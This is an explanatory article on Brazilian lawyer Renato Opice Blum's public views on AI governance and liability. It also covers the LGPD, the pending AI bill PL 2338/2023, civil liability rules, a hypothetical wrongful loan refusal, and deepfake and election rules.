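# Renato Opice Blum on AI regulation and liability in Brazil

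## His career and the Brazilian law he comments on

Renato Opice Blum is a Brazilian lawyer and economist who practises in São Paulo. His field is digital law, the Brazilian term for legal work on the internet, data, software, online crime and AI. He is a founding partner and the chairman of Opice Blum Advogados. He also teaches and often speaks at legal and corporate events, where Brazilian journalists quote him on how companies should use AI and what the law requires of them.

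The background to those comments is a law and a bill. The Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), the general data protection law of 2018, already applies to AI systems that handle information about people. PL 2338/2023, Brazil's main AI bill, has passed the Senate and is pending in the Chamber of Deputies.

### Lawyer, author and lecturer

Opice Blum graduated in economics in 1994 and in law in 1995, and earned a master's in business administration in 2014, according to an older biography on the Opice Blum website. The same biography lists him as an arbitrator (a private judge whom the parties accept in place of a court) at the chambers of the São Paulo and Paraná industry federations. He founded the firm with José Roberto Opice Blum, who was an appellate judge in São Paulo for 24 years and, according to the Opice Blum site, helped to computerise the courts. A 2017 essay collection marked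 the firm's twentieth anniversary, which puts its founding at about 1997. The firm was then called Opice Blum, Bruno, Abrusio e Vainzof, a name that may help in searching for his older statements.

He was writing about computers and the law well before Brazil had a data protection statute. His first listed book, from 1999, covered the legal and economic aspects of the "millennium bug", the date fault that many people feared would stop computers on 1 January 2000. The 688-page *Direito Eletrônico: a internet e os tribunais* ("Electronic law: the internet and the courts") followed in 2001. In 2006 he edited a manual of electronic and internet law with Marcos Bruno, still a partner, and Juliana Abrusio.

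From 2018 his publications turn to personal data, with a commentary on the European Union's data protection regulation (the GDPR), another on the LGPD in 2019, and two edited volumes in 2020. One volume covers complying with the law and the other covers the data protection officer, the person who deals with the public and the regulator about an organisation's use of data. AI first appears in a 2017 chapter, written with Abrusio, on augmented reality and artificial intelligence. In 2018 he published a chapter of his own, *Inteligência artificial: observações jurídicas sobre a tecnologia em ascensão* ("legal observations on a rising technology"), five years before the present bill existed.

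That long head start and his standing among lawyers probably both explain a good part of his presence in the press. Chambers, a legal directory that ranks lawyers in bands, with Band 1 the highest, places him in Band 3 for data protection in Brazil and Band 4 for technology. Best Lawyers' page *Renato Opice Blum* lists him as a recognised lawyer in Brazil since 2013, in fields including technology and media law. These directories rely heavily on the opinions of clients and peers, so they are decent evidence of his reputation but poor evidence that he reads a given statute correctly.

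His posts need more care, because old biographies stay online for years. The newest one appears in Insper's *9th Privacy & AI Talks* (2026), the programme of an event that the firm and Insper, a São Paulo business school, held in February 2026. Insper lists him then as president of the commission on new technologies, neurorights and AI at the Instituto dos Advogados de São Paulo (IASP), the São Paulo lawyers' institute. ("Neurorights" are proposed legal protections for brain data and mental privacy.) An earlier biography, 

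IAPP's *Renato Blum*, gives him the presidency of an IASP commission on information technology, so his work there goes back some way.

Insper also names him as a *conselheiro* (board member or adviser) of Europrivacy, a scheme that certifies compliance with the GDPR. Older biographies, such as ITechLaw's, list him as a member of Europrivacy's board of senior experts. The firm has a business interest in Europrivacy too, and one of its partners, Tiago Furtado, presented the firm's partnership with the scheme at the February event.

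Opice Blum's presidency of ABPDados, a Brazilian data protection association, is less certain. The Sedona Conference's undated *Renato Opice Blum* and the firm's older biography, whose latest entries date from 2020, both list the post, but Insper does not. He therefore held it at some point around 2020, and nothing confirms that he held it in 2026.

According to the February 2026 list, he also coordinates innovation and AI within a technology commission of the São Paulo bar, directs the defence and security department of FIESP, the state's industry federation, and sits on councils at FIESP and at FECOMERCIO, its counterpart for commerce. Both federations represent employers, which is relevant to his comments on the burden of regulation. His listed teaching posts are at Insper, ESPM, FAAP, EBRADI, EPD and Mackenzie.

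### The LGPD and its regulator

The LGPD sets out when others may use a person's data and how that person can object. It applies to individuals, companies and public bodies, as ANPD's *Perguntas Frequentes* explains. Its stated aim is to protect liberty, privacy and the free development of personality.

Article 5 of the law defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. This includes names and taxpayer numbers, as well as customer codes and location histories that someone can trace to an individual, but not information about a company alone. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, including health, biometric and genetic data, religion, political opinion and racial or ethnic origin. The law does not cover anonymised data unless someone can reverse the anonymisation with reasonable effort.

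The law permits the processing of personal data only on certain grounds, called legal bases. Article 7 lists ten for ordinary data. Consent is the best known, but a company may also rely on a legal obligation, a contract with the person, or its own "legitimate interests" where the person's rights do not outweigh them. A shop that uses a customer's address to deliver a parcel can rely on the contract. If it later feeds its customer list into an AI tool that predicts who will pay late, it must also have a legal basis for that use. Article 20 applies more directly to AI. It lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing, such as a credit score.

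The ANPD enforces all this. It issues regulations, receives complaints, inspects organisations and imposes penalties, including fines of up to 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per infraction. Congress created it in 2019, and its first board took office in late 2020. Its remit has grown since. *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, by the agency's president, Ortunho Junior (2025), gives a timeline that includes the 2022 constitutional amendment making data protection a fundamental right and the September 2025 decree putting the ANPD in charge of the ECA Digital, a new statute on children online.

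The ANPD began as the *Autoridade* Nacional de Proteção de Dados and is now an *Agência*, the name used in Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026), which sets out its structure. It has also become more willing to punish. Palhares (2026), in *O novo normal da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, writes that the regulator had mainly educated companies and written rules, but had opened 24 sanctioning proceedings by the end of July 2026. Companies now have more reason to follow advice to put their data practices in order than they did when Opice Blum was publishing his handbooks.

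### The AI bill, PL 2338/2023

In 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, appointed a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for several AI bills already before Congress. The commission delivered its draft that December, and Pacheco introduced it as PL 2338 in May 2023.

A temporary Senate committee then reworked it, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, the member who writes the report and the text put to a vote. Senators filed more than 240 amendments in all. The Senate approved Gomes's substitute text on 10 December 2024 and archived seven rival or related bills, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. Four senators voted against: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. An opinion article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) calls the vote unanimous, which the official record contradicts.

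The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, and the Chamber set up a special committee to examine it. The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research and advocacy organisation. The *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) called for a report by 25 November and a committee vote before the end of the year.

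The timetable slipped badly. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an early vote because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*). Motta also wanted an understanding with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Such an understanding matters because, under Article 65 of the Constitution, a bill that the second house amends goes back to the first, so senators could remove much of a Chamber text they dislike.

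By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). No vote has been reported since, so the bill appears to be still pending in early December 2026, with the approval of one house and no legal force.

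A second bill now accompanies PL 2338, which describes a national system for regulating AI, known as the SIA, that the ANPD would coordinate. On 8 December 2025 the presidency sent Congress a separate text to establish that system, as IAB Nacional's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025) records. CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, has written a technical note on this second bill, PL 6237/2025. The proposals were probably split because, under the constitution, only the president may propose laws that organise federal executive bodies, and PL 2338 came from a senator.

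According to Brasil de Fato, the Senate's version would give the SIA a residual role. Existing regulators would keep the lead in their own sectors, and the SIA would have full powers where no such regulator exists. A bank and a recruitment start-up could therefore answer to different authorities for similar software.

The bill sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people's lives and fundamental rights. It bans systems that pose excessive risk, such as autonomous weapons and systems that use subliminal techniques to steer behaviour, and allows real-time facial recognition in public spaces only in specific cases. High-risk systems would have to undergo an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of their likely effects on people. Brasil de Fato's examples of high-risk uses include autonomous vehicles, health care and selection for jobs or university places. Everything else falls under the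 general rules on data protection and fundamental rights. The risk level depends on the use as well as the technology, so face recognition used to unlock a phone ranks far below face recognition used to monitor a crowd. Some commentators, including one in Jornal Empresas & Negócios, count a fourth, "limited" tier between high and low.

The bill also contains articles on civil liability, which could also change before a final vote. Any remark by Opice Blum about "the AI bill" needs a date, because the text he had in mind in 2023 is not the one the Senate passed, and the Chamber may produce another version.

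### Whose words count as his

Opice Blum's public record on AI consists of press interviews, talks at events, signed articles and books. The clearest evidence of his views is work he wrote alone, such as the 2018 chapter. Many of his books are collections he edited, and an editor may not agree with every contributor. The 2020 volume on data protection officers had three editors, including Henrique Fabretti Moraes, now the firm's chief executive.

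Press reports mix quotation with summary. Money Report's *Renato Opice Blum*, published on 1 November 2026, draws on a talk he gave at an event the magazine organised. It quotes him as saying "Tudo hoje é digital" ("everything today is digital"), but much of the surrounding explanation is the reporter's paraphrase, which is good evidence of his general view and weaker evidence of his exact position.

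Event programmes give even less information about his views, since a talk's title gives his topic but not his conclusions. Fenalaw (2026), a legal trade fair, scheduled him to open and close a day of talks on 28 October 2026, and the title of his opening talk refers to AI, agency and humans. CESA (2025), an association of law firms, lists him, Núria Lopes and Alexandre Atheniense as speakers on handling AI and cybersecurity incidents, so a summary of such a session could reflect the views of any of the three.

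Not all of the firm's output on AI is Renato Opice Blum's own. The firm's web page *Artificial Intelligence*, which offers services such as drafting companies' AI governance policies, is unsigned marketing. His colleagues also do much of the firm's AI work. Legal 500's directory entry *Opice Blum Advogados* names him as leader of the technology practice, but Marcos Bruno as the co-head who concentrates on AI and data protection. Legal 500's entry on data privacy calls Fabretti the "go-to name" for data protection and AI work.

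These partners speak for themselves, and Opice Blum's chairmanship does not make their articles his opinions. At the February 2026 event, Fabretti and Bruno sat on separate panels, and Opice Blum had only the last 15 minutes. In *ANPD'S 2026 reorganization*, Furtado and Nascimento, two lawyers at the firm, describe the ANPD as a mature regulator. Opice Blum may well agree, but partners in one firm can disagree about a bill or a court ruling. A view counts as his only if he has signed it or a named source attributes it to him personally.

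## AI regulation, company governance and professional work

Opice Blum's fullest recent statement on AI is a talk that Money Report covered on 1 November 2026, and most of it is advice to company owners and executives. The article, by Lucas Andrade, mentions regulation only as something companies must cope with and does not mention PL 2338.

### The case for governance

Opice Blum said that "the minimum every business owner needs today" is "an organisation based on governance". AI governance means the standing rules, roles, records and checks by which an organisation controls its use of AI. In a small shop, that could be a list of approved tools and a rule about which customer data staff may type into them, but a hospital would need far more. Andrade does not report what Opice Blum thinks the minimum contains.

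His reason is that companies have to handle new business opportunities and new risks at the same time, with the risks coming from security, privacy and regulation. This is a decent argument for having some controls, but an owner can't work out from it how many to have, which is usually the harder and more expensive question.

He also says, in Andrade's paraphrase, that putting processes and controls in place is now a permanent activity rather than a project with a beginning, a middle and an end, because the technology keeps changing. This is probably the best supported of his claims. A supplier can replace the model behind a chatbot without asking its customers, and employees can start using a tool that nobody has approved. A review completed before such changes would not cover them. A company that built its controls around the Senate's text of December 2024 would also have to look at them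 again if the Chamber passed a different one. However, a firm with a single low-risk tool might need only a short review each year.

His third claim, that governance brings a competitive advantage, has less support than the headline suggests. The headline credits him with saying that whoever can combine AI, governance and human talent will have the advantage, but that sentence does not appear in the article. In the article, the quoted words "competitive advantage" refer to the combination of human experience, business knowledge and intelligent use of technology. Opice Blum may well have said that governance has gone beyond compliance and become a "strategic differentiator", but the article presents this in the words of the reporter, Andrade, rather than as a quotation.

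This claim is also in some tension with the first one. If every business needs governance as a minimum, having it should not set a company apart. Both claims can hold if many competitors still lack that minimum, or if some companies handle governance much better than others. For example, a software supplier that can show a bank how it tests its AI may win a contract over a rival that cannot. Opice Blum gives no such example or any figures in the article, so the advantage is plausible but unproven.

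Finally, he again cites the pace of change to argue that companies can either adapt quickly or risk falling behind. Either "we surf the tsunami" of AI, he says, or we wait for it to arrive. This argument is weak because it leaves out a sensible middle course, in which a company lets others find the faults in a new tool and buys a cheaper, better version a year later. Speed can also conflict with governance, since checks take time. But he evidently does not favour speed regardless of risk. Six weeks earlier, Jornal de Brasília's *Renato Opice Blum alerta sobre os riscos e a responsabilidade* (2026) presented him as warning about the risks of AI and explaining how companies should deal with its errors.

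### The firm's interest in the advice

Opice Blum's firm sells AI governance services. Its web page *AI Governance* advertises a method with 11 "pillars" and more than 114 indicators. The firm says it drew these from published standards and guidance, including work by NIST, the US standards agency, and HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing how AI affects human rights and democracy. It offers to design governance around a client's sector and internal projects, put it into practice with less bureaucracy, and monitor compliance with the applicable rules. The contact for these services is Henrique Fabretti, the firm's chief executive. Another page on the firm's website advertises training on AI and data protection for clients' employees.

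Opice Blum's advice matches the services his firm sells fairly closely. If every business owner needs governance and the work never ends, every owner is a possible client who may keep paying. The warning about falling behind is also useful to a firm that sells training. None of this implies bad faith, and a lawyer who has worked on digital risk for decades would probably believe in governance even if his firm did not sell it. But people who hear the advice from him should know that he chairs a firm that sells this service.

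A commercial interest does not make Opice Blum's advice wrong, and much of it stands up without his authority. The LGPD already applies to companies that put customer data into AI tools, and the ANPD can fine them for violations. NIST publishes its AI risk framework for free, so a company can act on much of what he says without hiring his firm or any other.

The reply is less convincing on the scope of the advice. An adviser who stands to gain is more likely to recommend too much than too little, and "every business owner" is a very broad group. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write photo captions needs to know whether anyone is pasting customers' details into it, but it does not need 114 indicators. Opice Blum's claim about the minimum is sound if it is read as a call for controls in proportion to the risk. If it meant that every company should buy a full governance programme, it would need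 evidence on costs and benefits, which the article does not provide.

### Where he stands on the AI bill

Migalhas and ConJur, two Brazilian legal news sites, do not appear to have published any statement by Opice Blum on whether Brazil needs an AI law, how strict it should be, who should enforce it or whether it should follow the European model. The general press may have published one.

In December 2025 the firm and Insper held the *8th Privacy & AI Talks*, an event on AI regulation and governance. Opice Blum's colleagues Fabretti and Camila Guimarães, who manages privacy and data protection work at the firm, spoke on a panel about what was new in PL 2338 with André Filipe Batista, Insper's chief technology officer. Opice Blum is not on the programme.

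In the months before Opice Blum's talk, Congress had still not settled some basic questions about the bill. On 3 August 2026, its advisory council on the media debated whether journalists and other content producers should be paid for material that AI tools use, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026). Startupi described companies as facing a regulatory vacuum while also having to meet strict election rules from the TSE, the court that runs Brazilian elections. "Vacuum" is an overstatement, since the LGPD applies whatever happens to the bill. But the delay gives companies a reason to write their own rules, which Opice Blum told them to do while the bill was still unsettled.

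His advice can be compared with two positions in the wider debate. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) make the case for the bill in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, which Folha de S.Paulo published in July 2025. Bruno Bioni founded Data Privacy Brasil. Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur of the commission of jurists that drafted the original text, so she is partly defending her own work. Virgilio Almeida is a former federal secretary for information technology policy.

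They reject the idea that regulation kills innovation, citing Pix, Brazil's popular instant payment system, which the central bank developed with financial institutions under close regulation. They also deny that PL 2338 copies the European Union's AI Act, which they call prescriptive, centralised and likely to date quickly. They prefer the Brazilian bill's approach, which relies on existing regulators and sets duties according to risk. For example, an AI system that controls farm irrigation would not need an algorithmic impact assessment, while one that decides who can receive social assistance would face much stricter requirements.

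"Texas" in their title stands for deregulation meant to attract technology companies. They see the same approach in a Goiás state law, which they criticise for putting the rights of AI developers and operators ahead of those of the people affected. They also object that a unit under the state government's secretariat would enforce the law, exposing enforcement to political pressure.

Bioni and colleagues slightly oversimplify the comparison with Europe when they describe the Brazilian approach as regulating uses after the fact (*ex post*) and the European one as regulating in advance (*ex ante*). PL 2338 would require studies of a system's likely effects for high-risk uses, and these are most useful before anyone starts using the system. The European law also grades duties by risk. Bioni and colleagues' argument about enforcement is stronger, because a health regulator knows more about hospitals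 than a new AI agency would.

Splitting the work among regulators could lead two of them to give a company conflicting orders. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025) proposes that the coordinating authority mainly write general rules to secure a minimum of uniformity. The regulators would share a single rulemaking agenda, make some decisions jointly and have a procedure for resolving conflicts. This would require changes to both PL 2338 and the 2019 law on regulatory agencies.

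*Regulação da IA* (Becker and Prado, 2025) expresses more concern about a bad law than about having no law. Daniel Becker and Luis Fernando Prado are partners in two other law firms, and Prado sits on the advisory council of a Brazilian AI association. Correio Braziliense printed the article beside one on language models on 29 May 2025 and put both lawyers' names at the top of the page, so one of them may have written it alone.

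They see PL 2630, the "Fake News bill" on digital platforms, as a past mistake in which a legitimate concern about disinformation got lost in a separate fight over the economic power of big technology companies. They want Congress to keep AI and platforms in separate laws and to regulate the concrete effects of AI instead of the technology in the abstract. They also call for "regulated self-regulation", in which companies propose protocols and safeguards and the state supervises them.

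Their strongest point is about PL 2630, since a bill that addresses several disputes at once can attract the opponents of each. They are less convincing on Europe. They treat the EU's code of practice as a tacit admission that rigid laws are not enough, but the AI Act provides for such codes. They also link the code to the Global Partnership on AI, apparently because that body and "general-purpose AI", the code's actual subject, are both abbreviated GPAI. These errors weaken the European example as evidence for flexible rules, but they do not refute the case for such rules. They also date the Senate's vote to 2023, a year too early.

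Despite their rhetoric, both camps want rules that depend on how people use AI, and both accept some role for companies in writing them. Bioni and colleagues, for example, praise the bill for "co-regulation" and for sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The camps disagree mainly about how much the statute should fix in advance and how far to trust companies to propose the rest.

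Opice Blum's advice fits either position. Under PL 2338, a company's internal records would help it show a regulator that it had met its duties. Under regulated self-regulation, internal governance would matter even more, because companies would write the first draft of the rules. In the talk, he does not say what the state should do about a company that ignores the "minimum". His answer would place him in the debate, and his posts at two employers' federations are not enough to infer it.

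### Beginners, lawyers and the courts

According to Andrade in the Money Report article, Opice Blum said that AI tools already let people early in their careers do certain tasks at a level once associated with more experienced colleagues, and that this changes how companies train people and build teams. He also argued for mixing generations, because older staff bring experience and younger staff bring agility and ease with technology.

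He was speaking about professionals in general. He coordinates innovation and AI on a commission of the São Paulo bar, but there are no known public statements by him on how lawyers and courts should check AI output, deal with invented citations, keep clients' information confidential or train junior lawyers.

Legal work is nevertheless a good test of the claim. A first-year lawyer can use a language model to draft a fluent appeal in minutes, and the draft may read like the work of a senior colleague. It may also cite a judgment that does not exist. A lawyer who knows the case law is more likely to notice this, while a beginner may not know what to be suspicious of. The tool can therefore improve a beginner's drafting without much improving their ability to check it. This makes Opice Blum's qualification, "certain tasks", important, along with his argument for keeping experienced people on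 the team.

Correio Braziliense's *O futuro da Justiça pode ser tecnológico, mas precisa continuar humano* (2026) cites a survey by the São Paulo section of the Ordem dos Advogados do Brasil (OAB), the national bar, in which 77% of lawyers said they used AI tools and 91% saw an improvement in the technical quality of their work. The 91% figure measures lawyers' opinions of their own work, which presumably don't account for errors they missed, such as invented citations.

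Leaders of the bar have been more explicit than Opice Blum about the conditions for using AI. In the same newspaper, Márcio Nogueira, president of the OAB in Rondônia, says that AI can make the courts more efficient provided it does not replace human responsibility. Souza (2026), in *Coriolano Camargo*, reports that Camargo, who chairs the São Paulo section's commission on digital law, wants human supervision and accountability when lawyers and courts use AI, and better digital education. The São Paulo section has also taken action against a legal technology company. Aragão (2026), in *A advocacia entre o "Enter" na inovação ou o Delete na IA*, says this started an argument about the role of AI in legal practice and the limits of regulating it.

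The harder problem for Opice Blum's optimism about beginners is whether firms will keep hiring them. *IA revoluciona a rotina dos advogados mas também fecha portas* (2025), a press article reproduced by the law firm Demarest, describes Mandaliti Advogados, a São Paulo firm that specialises in employment cases. In 2013 the firm founded Finch, a legal technology company that uses AI to manage Mandaliti's cases and also sells the service to other firms. Renato Mandaliti, the founding partner, says the business grows by up to 20% a year and has cut its number of lawyers from 1,000 to 300.

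This example comes from one firm, whose founder has a product to sell. High-volume employment litigation is also unusually repetitive, so the same cut would be much harder in a practice that handles a few complicated disputes. Finch now employs 840 people, so not all the work disappeared, though many of them presumably do jobs that a law graduate would not recognise as legal practice. Even so, the case shows that a tool that makes each lawyer more productive can lead a firm to employ far fewer of them. Many lawyers also learn the trade on routine cases. A firm that stops giving those cases to beginners will need another way to train the experienced staff on whom Opice Blum's mixed teams depend, and he does not suggest one in the article.

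## Liability for AI errors, misuse of personal data and deepfakes

On 17 September 2026, Jornal de Brasília ran an article about Opice Blum in Kátia Flávia's entertainment column. According to the headline and subheading, he warns about the risks of AI and responsibility for its use, and explains how companies and users should deal with errors, personal data and responsibilities as AI advances.

So he expects something of users as well as companies. But in Portuguese, *responsabilidade* can mean either a general duty to take care or legal liability, and a warning about the first doesn't establish whom a victim can sue. He is not known to have said publicly how the developer, the company deploying a system and its user should share liability for harm, or whether a victim should have to prove fault. He may have addressed these questions on LinkedIn. *Olhar Opice* (June 2026), the monthly newsletter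 of his firm, Opice Blum, reports that LinkedIn recognised him as a "Top Voice" in 2026.

### Fault and strict liability in present law

Brazil has no liability statute written for AI, so courts apply the general ones. They start with the fault rule in Articles 186 and 927 of the Civil Code, which requires anyone who harms another person through intent, negligence or imprudence to pay for the damage. If a company's AI tool wrongly flagged a small supplier as a fraudster and the company warned others in the trade, the supplier would have to show that the company was careless, perhaps because nobody checked the alert, and that the warning led to lost business.

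Carelessness is hard to prove when a system behaves in ways its makers did not foresee. Coelho and Toschi (2026) argue in *Responsabilidade civil por decisões autônomas de sistemas de inteligência artificial* that traditional legal concepts need to be adapted to such autonomous and unpredictable systems.

Article 927 of the Civil Code imposes strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, where a statute provides for it or where the defendant's normal activity by its nature creates a risk to other people's rights. Some Brazilian lawyers want to apply the risk clause to false or harmful output from generative AI. The argument for this is that a language model will make some mistakes however carefully a company runs it, and the company that profits from the model should compensate people for the harm. One objection is that "AI" is too broad a category to be risky by nature, since it includes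 spam filters. A court could reasonably apply the clause to a system that steers lorries but not to one that sorts email.

Consumers have an easier route because the Consumer Code of 1990 makes manufacturers and importers strictly liable for harm from defective products, and suppliers strictly liable for harm from defective services. A supplier can avoid liability by proving that there was no defect, or that the consumer or a third party was solely to blame. A service is defective if it lacks the safety a consumer can reasonably expect, so a wrong answer from an AI system is not automatically a defect. Self-employed professionals, however, are liable only if they are at fault. A lawyer who files an appeal full of invented judgments would therefore be liable to the client only if careless, though carelessness should not be difficult to prove.

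These rules overlap, and one incident can easily involve all of them. *Responsabilidade civil na era da inteligência artificial*, by Teixeira, Roque and Soares, examines the Consumer Code alongside the rules on the internet and personal data. Whichever statute applies, the defendant is a person or an organisation, because an AI system has no legal personality and no money.

### What the bill would change

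Article 27 of the 2023 version of PL 2338 required the supplier or operator of an AI system to repair the harm it caused, whatever the system's degree of autonomy. For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, liability was strict, and each party was liable to the extent of its part in the harm. For all other systems, the bill presumed fault, so the defendant had to prove it had acted properly. Consumer cases stayed under the Consumer Code.

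The Senate dropped this two-level scheme. Its text also leaves consumer cases to the Consumer Code, but returns other cases to the Civil Code and any applicable special statute. To choose between fault and strict liability, a judge would consider the system's autonomy and degree of risk, and whether the parties already have their own liability regime. The judge would have to reverse the burden of proof if the victim was at a disadvantage or if how the system works made proof excessively difficult.

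The 2023 version was better for victims outside consumer law, who would have known before suing that they did not need to prove fault. But its list of high-risk uses, drawn up mainly to decide which systems need impact assessments, would also have been used to determine liability in private lawsuits. A company could have faced strict liability for a trivial error because its product was on the list. The Senate's approach avoids that but creates some uncertainty, since two judges could weigh "autonomy" differently in similar cases. Reversing the burden of proof makes up for part of what victims lost.

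The Chamber has not voted on the bill, so the Senate's liability articles are still the current version. Opice Blum is not known to have commented on either version.

### Personal data and automated decisions

Under Article 42 of the LGPD, an organisation that causes harm by breaking data protection law must pay compensation, whether the harm is financial or moral (such as distress or loss of reputation). The main defendant is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. An operator, which processes data on the controller's behalf, is jointly liable if it breaks the law or ignores the controller's lawful instructions. A judge can reverse the burden of proof here too.

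Lawyers disagree about whether this liability is strict. The article does not mention fault, which favours the victim. But a defendant can avoid liability by proving that it did not violate data protection law. Many of that law's duties amount to taking reasonable care, so this can look much like proving an absence of fault. The dispute matters less in consumer relations, because Article 45 keeps the Consumer Code's rules in force.

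In 2023 the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law, held that a leak of ordinary personal data does not by itself entitle the victim to moral damages. The victim has to prove actual harm.

Article 20 gives people the right to a review of automated decisions and to clear information about the criteria and procedures behind them. The company can withhold trade secrets, but the ANPD may then audit the system for discrimination. A 2019 amendment weakened the right to a review by removing Congress's original requirement that a human carry it out, so a company can arguably use another algorithm to do the review.

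Training AI on personal data also requires a legal basis. In July 2024 the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train its generative AI. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to object. The case shows that the regulator will accept training on personal data under conditions. Opice Blum is not known to have commented publicly on such training. An unsigned article in the July 2026 issue of Opice Blum's *Olhar Opice* advises companies to check where training material came from and under what licence, but it is about copyright.

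### An illustration: a refused loan

This example is invented and is not from Opice Blum. A woman applies for a loan of R$20,000. A credit bureau has attached a stranger's unpaid debt to her taxpayer number. The lender's AI system, built by a software company, reads the bureau's file and refuses the loan within seconds.

She can first ask the lender to review the decision under Article 20 and to disclose what information it used and where it came from. She can also make the bureau correct the record. Under the Consumer Code, the bureau then has five working days to pass the correction on to those who received the wrong data. None of this entitles her to the loan, because the lender may still decide after seeing the corrected file that her income is too low.

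The most useful authority on compensation is a 2014 STJ ruling on credit scoring. The court held that scoring is lawful, but that a consumer can claim moral damages for a proven wrongful refusal of credit based on incorrect or outdated data. It also held the lender that consulted the data, the bureau that kept the database and the source of the data strictly and jointly liable for abuses. The applicant can therefore sue the lender, the bureau or both, and leave them to divide any compensation owed.

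She must show that the data was wrong, that it led to the refusal and that she suffered harm, but she does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A judge may shift some of this burden to the lender, which holds the records. The most likely dispute is over whether the data led to the refusal, since the lender may say it would have refused her anyway. She also needs evidence of any financial loss. If she borrowed the same sum elsewhere for a year at 40% interest instead of 30%, and repaid it all at the end, she would pay R$2,000 more.

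The software company is harder to hold liable. If its model correctly processed a false debt, it is difficult to call the model defective. Her claim would be stronger if the software itself had matched the wrong taxpayer number or failed to apply a correction.

The Senate text would change little for her. The Consumer Code would still govern the claim, although the judge would have less discretion to refuse to reverse the burden of proof. The bill's rights to an explanation and to human review could help her more, but they apply only to high-risk systems. The 2023 bill listed credit scoring as high-risk, but the Senate's list appears not to name it. The Senate's list does cover access to essential private services, though lenders would probably dispute whether a personal loan qualifies.

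The result could be different if the applicant were a company seeking working capital. The LGPD does not protect data about companies, and courts often decline to treat a business borrowing for its operations as a consumer. The company might have to prove fault under the Civil Code or persuade a judge that automated lending is risky by nature. The choice between the two versions of the bill would matter in this case, because the 2023 text made liability for high-risk systems strict even outside consumer law.

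Opice Blum's stated position settles only a small part of this case. He wants companies to have standing controls and to deal with AI errors, so a lender with no way to trace or correct a bad refusal would clearly fall short of his advice. Good records would help the lender show what its system did but would not excuse it, because under strict liability even a careful lender must pay for harm caused by a defective service. He is not known to have said how the lender, the bureau and the software company should divide the cost. It is also unclear who the "users" in the Jornal de Brasília article are, since in this case the lender's staff use the AI and the applicant does not.

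### Deepfakes and fraud

There are no known statements by Opice Blum himself on deepfakes or AI-assisted fraud. His firm devoted the June and July 2026 issues of its newsletter to fraud and false identity. Both issues list him as a contributor, but he signed none of the articles.

The June issue recounts a case in which criminals cloned the voice of a German company's chief executive and persuaded an employee to send about $243,000 to an account in Hungary. According to the July issue of *Olhar Opice*, such fakes cannot be spotted reliably because detection tools miss some of them and flag some genuine recordings. The firm recommends confirming unusual requests through a separate channel, dividing approval between employees and setting limits in proportion to the risk. This advice is sound and most of it is inexpensive to follow. For example, an employee can call the chief executive back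 on a known number instead of judging whether the first voice was real.

Ricardo Nery, a lawyer at the firm, writes in the June issue of *Olhar Opice* that courts are shifting their focus from who committed a fraud to who should have detected it. He is right about the direction, but for banks the change is less recent than he suggests. Since 2012, the STJ has held banks strictly liable for third-party fraud that is part of the ordinary risk of banking. The newer dispute is over which frauds this covers, such as whether it includes those in which a customer is tricked into making the transfer.

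The two issues are also in tension on evidence. In June the firm reported an STJ ruling that upheld a loan contract signed electronically without a certificate from Brazil's official digital-signature system. The court relied on other evidence, including the borrower's documents and photograph. In July the firm warned that deepfakes had made visual proof questionable. A lender that relies mainly on a selfie is likely to have more trouble in court than the ruling implies. The firm also noted in July that adding biometric checks has drawbacks, because each check means collecting more data and security is not a legal basis of its own under the LGPD.

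A person whose face or voice appears in a deepfake can sue whoever made it under the Civil Code's protection of image and reputation. If the deepfake is used to sell something, the STJ does not require proof of loss. The usual obstacle is finding the maker. Victims can make this harder by deleting the post or keeping only a screenshot, and the firm advises them to preserve technical evidence first, for instance with a notary's record.

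Platforms are easier to find, and in 2025 the Supreme Court widened their liability for users' content. According to the firm, they may now be liable in a range of cases if they ignore a notice about unlawful material, with stricter rules for paid advertisements. For defamation, a platform generally still becomes liable only after a court order. Canaltech's *O dever de agir da inteligência artificial* (2026) discusses who is liable when an AI system itself encounters a threat.

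PL 2338 would require labels on synthetic content. The firm correctly objects that a label does not make it lawful to use someone's identity without permission. Fraudsters are also unlikely to add one. A government working group, the Grupo de Trabalho sobre deepfakes, has recommended going further, with a legal definition of deepfakes, an article devoted to them and specific protection against fake nudes.

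### The 2026 election rules

The TSE went further than Congress in 2024, when it amended its resolution on campaign advertising to ban deepfakes that help or harm a candidacy. The ban covers synthetic audio and video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person, even with that person's consent. Campaigns may use AI in other ways if they label the result. Candidates who break the ban can lose their registration or, if elected, their seat. Platforms that fail to remove prohibited content promptly can also be liable. The court revises the resolution before each general or municipal election, so the rules that applied in October 2026 may differ in places from the 2024 wording.

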